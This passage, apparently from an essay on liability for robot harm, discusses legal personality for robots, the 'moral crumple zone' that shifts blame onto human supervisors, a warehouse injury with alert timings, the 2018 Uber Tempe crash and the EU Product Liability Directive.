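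Unlike a company, however, a robot has no money or directors unless people provide them. Its maker or operator would have to pay for a fund or an insurance policy to compensate the worker, and the law can require either without making the robot a person. Legal personality could also let a maker avoid liability by giving each robot it sells a small fund and leaving injured people with nothing else to claim against. More than 150 experts opposed legal personality for robots in an open letter in 2018, an expert group advising the Commission found it unnecessary in 2019, and Parliament itself took the same view in 2020.

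### The supervisor as a moral crumple zone

Unlike a robot, a supervisor can be blamed for harm, even after having had little control over what happened. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

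In the warehouse, the alert appeared only 0.3 seconds before the impact, when the robot was already braking but needed longer than that to come to rest. The supervisor pressed the stop 1.7 seconds after the alert, but nobody watching that screen could have prevented the injury. A log that recorded the press but not the time of the alert would omit the evidence that the supervisor was not at fault.

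Responsibility would be less clear if the alert had come 15 seconds before the impact, while the supervisor was helping another robot. People who watched several simulated cars took 13 seconds on average to respond, so many attentive supervisors would also have been too late. Most of the responsibility would lie with whoever decided how many robots one person should watch. But a supervisor who had muted the alerts to watch a film would deserve some of the blame.

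The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe has elements of both. The safety operator was looking at her phone, and US investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. They also criticised Uber for inadequate safety procedures and poor oversight of its operators. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Elish's concept helps to explain why only the operator was convicted, though it doesn't show that she was blameless.

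The Product Liability Directive offers supervisors some protection against being blamed in civil cases. A manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the worker by pointing to a third party's mistake, such as the supervisor's, though it can still try to recover part of the sum from the contractor under national law. The directive has no effect on prosecutors, or on an employer who wants to dismiss the supervisor. Before holding a supervisor responsible, prosecutors and employers should have to show that most trained people would have prevented the harm with the same alert, screen and number of robots to watch.
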